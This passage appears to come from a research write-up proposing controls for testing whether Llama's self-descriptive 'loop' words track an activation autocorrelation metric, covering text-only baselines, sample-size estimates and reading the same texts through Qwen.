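### Predicting the metric without the words

The text-only test takes less work because it can start with the 50 unsteered Llama runs in Dadfar's archive. A first attempt could predict each run's autocorrelation from its token count, its share of repeated five-word sequences, the length of its list items and the topics it covers.

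Adding the number of "loop" words as a predictor always improves the prediction a little on the runs used to fit it, so the comparison has to use other runs. With 50 runs and four other predictors, even a meaningless word explains about 2% of the remaining variation on average. "Loop" would explain about 10% if its partial correlation with autocorrelation is 0.32, the value calculated earlier from assumed length correlations. A new study would need about 85 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for one of 0.2.

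Those few features are still a weak baseline, as the outside readers in the pain experiment show. A stronger baseline would be another language model trained to estimate the metric from the text with its self-descriptive words removed.

Song and colleagues' method for studying grammar suggests another comparison. A researcher could feed Llama's self-descriptions to Qwen, record Qwen's activations as it reads them, and compute the same metrics. Qwen would not be examining itself, and it would not have chosen the words. If the number of "loop" words correlated as strongly with autocorrelation in Qwen as in Llama, the text would be enough to explain the correlation. A correlation found only in Llama would be more interesting, but Llama might just process its own style of writing differently. Repeating the comparison with a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama would help show whether the correlation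 depends on the particular model that wrote the words.
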